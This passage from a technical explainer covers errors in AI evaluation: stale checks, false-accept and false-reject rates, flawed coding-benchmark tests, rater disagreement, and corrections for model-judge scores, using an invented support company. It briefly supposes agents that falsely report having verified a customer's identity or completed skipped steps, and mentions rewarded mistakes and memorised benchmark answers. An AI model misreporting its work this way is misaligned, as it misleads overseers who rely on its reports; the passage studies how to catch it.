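The meaning of a log's entries can change even when the log is complete. On 3 March 2026, the invented company began closing tickets after 24 hours of silence. Suppose the limit had been 72 hours. Before the change, a customer who replied after 30 hours was continuing an open ticket. Now the same reply counts as further contact after closure, so the ticket is no longer "resolved", even though the agent and the customer behaved the same way.

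Automatic checks also go out of date when the rules they enforce change. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the exact check is a policy written as program code. A stale version missing one rule decides 10.1% of all 124,416 contexts wrongly. The error rate in live traffic could be higher or lower, depending on how often the wrongly decided contexts come up.

### Measuring false accepts and false rejects

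When an automatic check supplies the training reward, a false reject denies the agent a reward it earned, and a false accept rewards a mistake that the agent may learn to repeat. Both error rates are easy to confuse with other percentages.

For example, suppose the invented company adds a program that compares the refund amount in a reply with the billing table. It checks 2,000 replies, accepting 1,800 and rejecting 200. Analysts then examine 100 accepted and 100 rejected replies, chosen at random. They find that 2 of the accepted replies are wrong and 40 of the rejected ones are right. Scaled up to all 2,000, the results are:

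| Invented example | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Amount is right | 1,764 | 80 |
| Amount is wrong | 36 | 120 |

The false-reject rate is 80/(1,764 + 80), or 4.3%, although 40% of the rejections were mistaken. The false-accept rate, the share of wrong amounts that the check misses, is 36/(36 + 120), or 23%. Because only 2% of the accepted replies were wrong, someone who reads only those replies would think the check is excellent.

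Published work also confuses these percentages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines both rates correctly, but it also cites a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based check rejected were right, and presents this as a false-negative rate. That figure corresponds to the 40% in the example, not to the 4.3%.

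The false-accept rate is also hard to estimate. With 2 errors in 100 accepted replies, the interval for the share of errors runs from about 0.6% to 7%, which puts the false-accept rate between 8% and 51%. The company can't just watch the reward instead of auditing accepted replies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are, in general, not enough to detect wrongly accepted results.

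### Checks that compare answers

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because they match the form of the answer and a correct answer can take many forms. If the key has π/4 and the model answers 45°, the check may count the answer as wrong.

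Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. To the nearest percent, at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On a dataset of general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. Comparing a weak model with a strong one can therefore understate how much better the strong one is.

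Huang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, as the reference. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. But GPT-4o only checked whether an answer matched the answer key, so these rates don't include errors in the key.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of program. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker configurations on 4,990 reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In the library's default configuration, 93% of the failures involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause one.

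Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the four percentages are based on totals ranging from 22,953 to 31,266. The rewrites also occur at different rates in real outputs, so a configuration that accepts 53.8% of them may reject far fewer than 46.2% of a model's correct answers.

One configuration also accepted some wrong answers. Because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was at least 10,000, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the reference was smaller. Its overall false-accept rate of 16% on this test therefore depended only on how many of the references were that large.

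Xin's method is useful because it needs no human labels. The invented company could rewrite "€1,250.00" as "1250 euros" and "EUR 1,250", and its refund check should accept all three. It could then change the amount by one euro in each version, and the check should reject them all.

### Checks that run code

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They can't cover every input, so they often accept incorrect programs. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, has fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) generated about 80 times as many tests in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* A language model wrote the first new inputs, a program produced many variations of them, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

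In one task, a program must return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. It passed all the original tests but failed one of the new ones. Across 26 models, the extended tests reduced pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the extended tests.

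Adding tests doesn't always make a measure better. Liu and colleagues found errors in HumanEval's reference solutions, and Gupta and Joshi put the share of solutions with errors at 11%. In a similar benchmark that Gupta and Joshi discuss, some programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and when someone inspected these programs, only about half were wrong. Another study had a language model write tests to repair a coding environment that accepted incorrect solutions. Of the new tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution, so the repair replaced false accepts with false rejects.

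### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the description of a problem and succeeds if its changes to the code pass hidden tests from the project's own fix. In 2024, OpenAI paid engineers to remove problems with unfair tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team verified the faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't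 mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. The audit found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. Auditing only problems that a model fails is likely to miss tests that accept incorrect work, though it is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, for 28.5% of sampled problems, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect solution that passed the tests.

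Overly strict tests don't affect all models equally, because a model that has seen the published solution can pass a test that rejects other models' correct solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes.

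OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

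The gap between 27.4% and 34.1% comes from disagreement between two reference methods, so it isn't a confidence interval. Both percentages assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, so any fault the filter missed would raise them. This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose that as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

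The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the 80.3 come from broken tasks. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 14.4 points. Those passes could reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory, and the score alone can't show which.

### What the record must state

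For a log, the coverage entry must show how many events the company expected and how many it received. For a check, the version entry should include the software environment, as Xin recommends. Given the audits, the record must also state how the cases behind each error rate were chosen. The entries below are invented and would go into each component's general record.

| What to state | Resolved tickets (log) | Refund amount (check) |
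|---|---|---|
| Definition in force | Closed, no further contact within 7 days; closing rule of 3 March 2026 | Amount in the reply equals the amount in the billing table |
| Version and settings | Log format 14; one count per event identifier | Check version 6; ignores spaces and final punctuation; no tolerance |
| Expected and received | 10,000 tickets opened, 9,600 closing events | 2,060 replies, 2,000 verdicts, 60 crashes |
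| Cut-off | Events up to 8 days after closure | Billing table as of 1 hour after the reply |
| Result and errors | 85% of recorded cases; 81.6% to 85.6% whatever the missing cases were; 83.2% ± 0.8 after follow-up | False-reject rate 4.3% (about 3% to 5%); false-accept rate 23% (8% to 51%) |
| Choice of audited cases | 100 of the 400 missing cases, at random | 100 accepted and 100 rejected replies, each at random |
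| Reference | Analyst reads server records and transcript | Analyst compares the reply with the billing table |
| When comparing versions | Group sizes and share of missing events for each version | Both error rates and share of crashes for each version |

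## Human raters and their disagreement

Two people who read the same reply often give it different scores, whereas an automatic check repeats its mistakes exactly. In the invented company, people supply the quality scores and the reviews for serious breaches. They may disagree because someone slipped, because the instructions were unclear, or because they have different but defensible views of what makes a good reply. Extra ratings average out slips, but they don't clarify the instructions or resolve differences in values.

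### Slips, unclear instructions and different judgements

| Cause | How the company can recognise it | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Raters change their own scores when they unknowingly rate the same episode again | Share of changed scores; number of ratings per episode |
| Unclear instructions | Raters explain their scores with different readings of the same sentence | Version of the instructions, with worked examples; separate results for each version |
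| Different judgements | Raters repeat their scores and agree on what the instructions mean | Who the raters are; scores by group; who decided which view counts |

Few evaluations include repeat ratings by the same rater, so slips are hard to separate from other causes of disagreement. Slips may be common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

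Missing information has much the same effect as an unclear instruction, because each rater fills the gap differently. In HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating language models' answers to health questions, physicians have tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%, so physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that has no settled answer. However, these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing the questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

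The causes of disagreement can be hard to tell apart, as this invented example shows. A customer asks for a refund 33 days after delivery, past the 30-day limit, and explains that she was in hospital. The agent politely refuses, cites the rule and offers a discount on her next order. Five raters from customer retention give the reply 2 out of 5, because a good human colleague would have asked a manager for an exception. Five raters from compliance give it 5, because the agent has no authority to make exceptions and other late customers got the same answer.

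Two weeks later all ten repeat their scores, so these aren't slips. The company then adds a line to the instructions telling raters to score compliance with the written refund policy, and all ten give the reply a 5. The retention staff still think the customer deserved better, but they now score by the standard the company chose. An instruction can remove almost any disagreement this way, so agreement after a rewrite doesn't show whether the old instructions were unclear or the raters held different standards. To find out, the company has to ask the raters for their reasons.

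This episode has no single true value until someone decides what the company wants, and a panel of senior managers might split as the raters did. The record should show the decision, who made it, and the individual scores given before it (five 2s and five 5s), rather than only their average of 3.5, which no rater gave.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even if the raters hardly ever agree on which replies are bad. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 replies:

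| Invented example | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 83 | 7 |
| Rater A fails | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86%. But if each had passed 90% of the replies at random, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

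A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each rater had passed half the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is 0.23. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. By convention, an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong claims, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026).

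For graded scores, measured agreement depends on how the statistic treats near misses. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student policy assistant's answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score to 55.8% of the 43 answers, and alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was lower because it counts neighbouring scores as full disagreement.

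### What the coefficients don't show

Kappa and alpha don't identify the cause of a disagreement. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' written responses, found very low agreement on one criterion in one task and traced it to a single rater. Retraining that rater might help, but if slips had caused the same alpha, more ratings would be needed instead.

Both coefficients are also unstable when one verdict is rare. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which had experts assess synthetic counselling sessions, therefore measured agreement on safety by the percentage of sessions with consensus rather than by alpha. That percentage can overstate agreement, because raters who never flag anything reach 100%. For serious breaches, the invented company would do better to report the overlap among flagged cases. In the table above, both raters failed only 3 of the 17 replies that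 at least one of them failed.

Percent agreement and agreement coefficients can differ widely. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of 336 multiple-choice questions, but alpha was 0.34. The paper treats alpha as the misleading number. But the 92% is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because at least two of three people always agree on a yes/no question and often agree when there are only a few options.

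Neither coefficient measures correctness. Like reliability, both stay the same when all raters share a constant bias, such as the 0.3 points for fluent prose.

### How much experts agree

Experts disagree a lot about long answers and finished work, even with careful procedures. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on whether a response met a specific criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they passed 77% of responses, they would have disagreed on about 35% by chance. The formula above then gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

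*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders who picked winners by coin toss would score 50%, and any other random mix of wins, losses and ties would score more, so the chance-corrected figure is at most 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordinal, although alpha has a version for ordinal scores.

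Calibration sessions, in which raters score the same cases and discuss the differences, don't always eliminate disagreement. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, kappa was still between 0.45 and 0.64. Raters can agree more on narrower questions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged sources using written standards they had not helped to write. On new cases, they reached an alpha of 0.83 when classifying the type of source and 0.69 on the other standard.

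These studies use different coefficients and scales, so their numbers can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. They do suggest that a kappa of 0.5 for overall quality would be ordinary for the invented company, even with experienced raters.

### Splitting the variance

The company can work out how many raters it needs with generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, but not with an agreement coefficient. The theory divides the variance of the ratings into parts with different causes. In its simplest form, a rating is the overall average plus an effect of the episode (some replies are better), an effect of the rater (some people are more lenient) and a remainder, which contains slips and anything particular to one rater's reaction to one episode.

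To estimate these parts, several raters have to score the same episodes. The invented company assumed earlier that its quality ratings had a reliability of 0.64. Suppose it now has its five raters score the same pilot tickets, and the total variance of 1.0 splits into 0.5 for episodes, 0.1 for raters and 0.4 for the remainder. The reliability of one rating is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.50

If three raters score each episode and the company averages their scores, the errors shrink by a factor of three:

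0.5 / (0.5 + (0.1 + 0.4)/3) = 0.75

The average score of a version is a separate matter. The company takes 300 new episodes and gives 60 to each of its five raters, so each episode gets one rating. The usual formula treats these as 300 independent ratings and gives an interval of ±1.96 × √(1.0/300), or ±0.11. But five people produced them, and if those five happen to be lenient, so is the average. The correct variance of the average is

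0.5/300 + 0.1/5 + 0.4/300 = 0.023

and the interval is ±0.30. Almost all of it comes from the middle term, which depends only on the number of raters.

| Invented example | Correct interval | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 300 episodes, 5 raters | ±0.30 | ±0.11 |
| 3,000 episodes, 5 raters | ±0.28 | ±0.04 |
| 300 episodes, 20 raters | ±0.18 | ±0.11 |

Using ten times as many episodes barely narrows the interval, while using four times as many raters narrows it by 40% with the same number of ratings. Extra episodes also make the usual formula more misleading. Its 95% interval would contain the true average about 54% of the time with 300 episodes and only 20% of the time with 3,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same decline for scores from model judges.

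The ±0.30 applies to raters of this kind in general. If the company only wants the opinion of these five people, the rater term drops out and ±0.11 is about right. The ±0.30 also depends on knowing the rater variance. If the company has to estimate the uncertainty from the averages of only five raters, the interval should be about 40% wider.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench grades to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to a remainder, which they interpret as noise in the physicians' judgements. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For pass/fail grades, the variance between graders of the same case is half their disagreement rate, which gives about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. So around 60%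 of the variance comes from physicians judging the same case differently, and around 40% from differences between cases.

Agreement between raters about one task doesn't make their scores a reliable measure of the person or agent who did it. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained raters scored 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. For emails, the reliability of one rating was 0.85 as a measure of how the learners ranked on that particular task. It fell to 0.54 as a measure of how well they write emails in general, because learners who did well on one email often did worse on another. These estimates are imprecise, with only 30 learners and two raters. Two raters can likewise agree perfectly about an agent's work on one ticket even if that ticket isn't typical of what the agent does.

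Song and colleagues also found that a third rater added little. This doesn't contradict the invented example, because they measured how reliably learners are ranked when the same raters score all of them. A lenient rater raises everyone's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Comparing versions with the same raters

The invented company can compare its current and new versions more precisely if the same raters score both. If five people score 300 episodes from the current version and five others score 300 from the new one, one group may happen to be more lenient. The variance of the difference is then 2 × 0.023, and its interval is ±0.42. If the same five people score both versions, with 60 episodes of each per person, their leniency cancels. This leaves only the episode and remainder terms, so the variance is 2 × 0.9/300 and the interval is ±0.15.

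Leniency cancels only if each rater is equally lenient towards both versions. Some may like the new version's short replies and others may find them rude. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that adding model judges reduces this part of the error but adding test cases doesn't, and the same algebra applies to people. If 0.02 of the rater variance of 0.1 reflects each rater's taste for a particular version, the interval for the difference grows from ±0.15 to ±0.23, and it would still be ±0.18 with unlimited episodes. To detect such tastes, the company should calculate the difference between versions separately for each rater.

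In small studies, the importance of rater disagreement can be easy to misjudge. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared agents with and without added skills on a research task. The two experts' quality ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two versions of the agent differed by only 0.39 points. The paper rightly calls its findings exploratory, but the difference between versions is not necessarily noise just because it is smaller than the difference between raters. The 0.67 is a gap between single ratings, while the 0.39 is a gap between averages. Averaging partly cancels random rating errors, and if both experts scored both versions, any constant difference in their leniency cancels completely.

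### Majority label or full distribution

Once several people have rated an episode, the company can reduce their ratings to one label or keep them all. The best argument for a majority label is that it removes mistakes. If three raters each make an independent mistake on 10% of pass/fail decisions, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Whether a reply disclosed another customer's address is a question of fact, so a dissenting vote on it is probably an error. Keeping that vote as a minority view would make the data worse. This would happen often, because at these error rates three raters split on 27% of episodes even if every episode has a clear answer.

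The argument for keeping the full distribution of ratings is that majority labels can hide the same objection every time. If 30% of the raters, representing 30% of customers, dislike being refused without a chance to talk to a person, they lose every vote. An agent trained on majority labels then has no incentive to change, because a reply that six out of ten raters accept earns the same reward as one that all ten accept. Borgohain and Mariathas add that the full distribution would make it possible to distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. It would also have kept more of the HealthBench data usable, since 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders and there is no majority when two graders disagree.

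Estimating the distribution of raters' opinions takes more ratings than most companies buy. Three raters drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time, so their ratings of a single episode are weak evidence of how opinion divides. The company can pool many similar episodes, such as all refusals of late refunds, and compare the scores across groups of raters.

Some teams ask raters to resolve their differences. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on industrial maintenance problems, had two experts rate 30 scenarios. Their scores differed by at least two points on some aspect of 7 scenarios. Each expert reread those scenarios with the other's scores in view, and the two discussed any remaining differences with a third person. The team revised a scenario or rejected it if the experts could not agree. This process catches slips and vague wording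 well, but rejecting unresolved scenarios removes the cases on which experts really differ. Such differences probably existed, since the paper attributes slightly lower agreement about realism to the experts' backgrounds in aerospace and rotating equipment.

The invented company should store every individual rating, because it can't recover the ratings from a majority label. The majority label is the better training target for policy steps and breaches, where a written rule decides, but for quality, the share of raters who accept a reply carries more information. The reward still has to be one number, so someone must decide how much each group's view counts.

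### Errors in the reference labels

Companies use human labels to estimate the error rates of cheaper measures, and mistakes in the labels distort the estimates. In the invented company, the model judge that looks for the identity check has true error rates of 20% for false accepts and 10% for false rejects. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 transcripts contain the check, and that human labellers mislabel 5% of the transcripts with the check and 5% of those without it, independently of the judge.

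The labellers mark 140 transcripts as lacking the check, of which 95 really lack it and 45 contain it. The judge passes 20% of the 95 and 90% of the 45, about 60 in all. Its false-accept rate therefore appears to be 60/140, or 43%, more than twice the true rate of 20%. The distortion is this large because good transcripts are common, so even a small share of mislabelled ones makes up about a third of the transcripts marked as lacking the check. The apparent false-reject rate is 10.4%, close to the true rate of 10%.

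If the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes, the judge looks better than it is. Suppose the agent sometimes writes that it has verified the customer's identity without doing so. All 20 of the judge's false accepts come from believing this claim, and the labellers also believe it in 10 of those cases. Their other labels are correct, so they now mark only 90 transcripts as lacking the check. The judge passes 10 of these, and its false-accept rate appears to be 11%. A larger calibration set would not correct either figure.

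Label errors also limit how well any judge can appear to perform. If all the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians came from accidental errors, equally likely in every case, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time, and a perfect judge would match a single physician's label only about 87% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with perfect labels, a small calibration set leaves uncertainty in the judge's corrected score that more automated judgements can't remove.

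Experts can also agree on a standard that doesn't serve the goal. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with those of certified human observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned. Models that agreed more with the observers did not match the learning estimates better, and in many cases matched them worse. The learning estimates are noisy, and the observers watched videos while the models only had transcripts, so this doesn't prove that the observers were wrong. But a company that chose its judge model only by its agreement with the observers would not know whether the model's scores were related to learning.

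## Model judges and how to correct their scores

A model judge costs far less than a human rater, so the invented company can run it on every episode. To measure the judge's error rates, the company needs cases that people have also labelled. It can then use those rates to correct the judge's average score and calculate how uncertain the corrected score is.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

The judge receives a prompt containing the policy, the transcript and a question, and a program extracts the verdict from the judge's response. In earlier examples, the question was about one step, the identity check. Suppose the company now wants one verdict per episode on whether the agent followed every required step.

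The judge passes most of the truly good episodes and some of the truly bad ones. If t is the true rate, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate, then on average

raw rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a = a + (1 − a − r)t

In the invented example, a is 0.30 and r is 0.05. An agent that never followed the policy would pass 30% of the time, and an agent that always followed it would pass only 95% of the time. A true rate of 50% produces a raw rate of 62.5%, and a true rate of 95% produces a raw rate of about 92%. The two kinds of error cancel out when t = a/(a + r), which is about 86% here. The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern for any imperfect judge.

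Error rates this high are realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems, and they find that model judges generally lean towards accepting. Some judges even accept worthless answers. Others lean towards rejecting, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its raw rate would understate the true rate of any agent that is right more than about 5% of the time.

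### The corrected rate and its interval

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

The denominator is Youden's index, J, used earlier to describe how much of the training signal remains when a judge makes errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where the true rate is the share of people who have a disease. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

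The company runs the judge on 2,000 episodes and gets a raw rate of 0.80. Its calibration set has 100 truly bad episodes, of which the judge passed 30, and 150 truly good ones, of which it rejected 8 (about 5%). The corrected rate is

(0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.77

The correction is small only because the true rate happens to be near the 86% at which the errors cancel. The interval changes much more. With n judged episodes and a calibration set of B bad and G good cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

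[raw(1 − raw)/n + (1 − t)² a(1 − a)/B + t² r(1 − r)/G] / (1 − a − r)²

The first term comes from the sampling of episodes, the second from estimating the false-accept rate, and the third from estimating the false-reject rate. Dividing by the square of J magnifies all three. With the company's numbers, this is

(0.00008 + 0.00011 + 0.00020) / 0.65² = 0.00092

The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points and an interval of 0.71 to 0.83. The naive interval around the raw rate, 0.78 to 0.82, is about a third as wide and doesn't contain the corrected rate. About 80% of the variance comes from the calibration set, so running the judge on unlimited episodes would only shrink the interval from ±6.0 points to ±5.3.

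Lee and colleagues also adjust for limited data, mainly by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count. Here the adjustment only moves the upper end of the interval from 0.83 to 0.84, but it matters more when there are only a dozen or so calibration cases of one kind.

The formula assumes that the human labels are right, and the previous section showed that wrong labels can badly distort a false-accept rate. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the live episodes as on the calibration set. An impossible result is a good sign that something is wrong. For example, a raw rate of 0.25 would give a negative corrected rate, because this judge should pass at least 30% of any large set of episodes.

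### Correcting a comparison of two versions

Suppose the new version gets a raw rate of 0.84 on 2,000 episodes, compared with 0.80 for the current version. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the false-accept rate cancels from the numerator, and the true gain is 0.04/0.65, or 6.2 percentage points. The raw scores understate the gain because the judge doesn't fully separate good episodes from bad ones.

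The interval for this gain is ±3.8 points. Treating the two corrected rates as independent would give about ±8, but both depend on the same estimates of a and r, so most of the calibration uncertainty cancels.

The result is quite different if the new version often writes that it has completed a step that it skipped, and the judge believes it. Suppose the false-accept rate for the new version is 0.45:

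(0.84 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45 − 0.05) = 0.78

The gain is now about 1 point. The raw scores are the same in both scenarios, so the company can't tell which one applies without calibration cases from the new version. A judge's error rates can also worsen during training, which makes old calibration cases unreliable even for the same agent.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without using the two error rates. The company draws a random sample of the live episodes, has people label them, and measures how much the judge's pass rate on that sample exceeds the human one. It then subtracts the difference from the raw rate.

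Suppose the company labels 250 random episodes and finds 192 good and 58 bad. The judge wrongly rejects 10 of the good ones and wrongly passes 17 of the bad ones, so it passes 7 too many, or 2.8% of the sample. Subtracting this from the judge's 80% pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 77.2%.

A refinement, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on live episodes − judge's rate on the sample)

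The best λ is 0 if the judge is useless, in which case the estimate uses only the human labels, and it moves closer to 1 as the judge becomes more accurate. In this example it is 0.64. All the methods below use the same 250 labels.

| Method (invented example) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 76.8% | ±5.2 points |
| Correction by error rates | 77.4% | ±6.1 points |
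| PPI | 77.2% | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 77.1% | ±4.0 points |

The correction by error rates does worse than using the labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate how often the judge errs and leaves out the fact that 77% of a random sample was good. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than the correction by error rates unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that for pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from the same data.

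These proofs require the labelled cases to be a random sample of the live ones. The company's first calibration set isn't, because it deliberately includes many bad episodes. Only 60% of its 250 episodes are good, and the judge passed 172 of them, or 68.8%. PPI would subtract the 8.8-point difference and give about 71%, and PPI++ would give about 67%. The correction by error rates still gives 77%, because it uses separate error rates for good and bad cases, which don't depend on the proportion of each in the set.

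Lee and colleagues simulated this problem by fixing the true share of good cases at 50% in the live data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Their correction remained unbiased, but PPI became biased. With error rates of 30% and 10%, as in their main simulation, PPI's bias would reach 10 percentage points at either end of that range.

However, they changed only the mix of good and bad cases and kept the judge's error rates the same. If live replies are longer or in a different style, the rates may change too, and then the correction based on error rates is also biased. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long replies. Chen and colleagues leave differences between calibration and live cases to future work.

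PPI++ is the better choice if the company can label a fresh random sample of live episodes, because the sample will reflect the current mix of good and bad cases and the judge's current error rates. If the labelled cases are older, or the company chose them to include enough bad ones, correcting by error rates is safer, provided the judge errs at the same rates on live episodes as on those cases.

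PPI also handles scores that aren't pass/fail. For the quality component, the company could subtract the average amount by which a judge's scores exceed the expert panel's. The correction by error rates needs a table showing how often each true score receives each judged score. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-level scale with a judge biased towards the middle levels. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250, the raw count was 312, and the corrected estimate was 265. The corrected estimate's standard error was about five times the raw count's, because the table has many more error rates to estimate from the same 200 labels.

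### Results on simulated and real judgements

In their main simulation, Lee and colleagues gave a judge a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 10%. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates, with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled cases per run. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate.

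They then tested the correction on real judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, the true value was each model's win rate in the human votes, and the calibration set was a random 10% of the votes. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

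Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 cases, of which 1% to 10% were labelled. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both good and bad cases, the correction by error rates gave intervals roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They also used Arena votes, from between 414 and 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They again labelled a random 10%, and used 90% intervals:

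| Method | Average width of a 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
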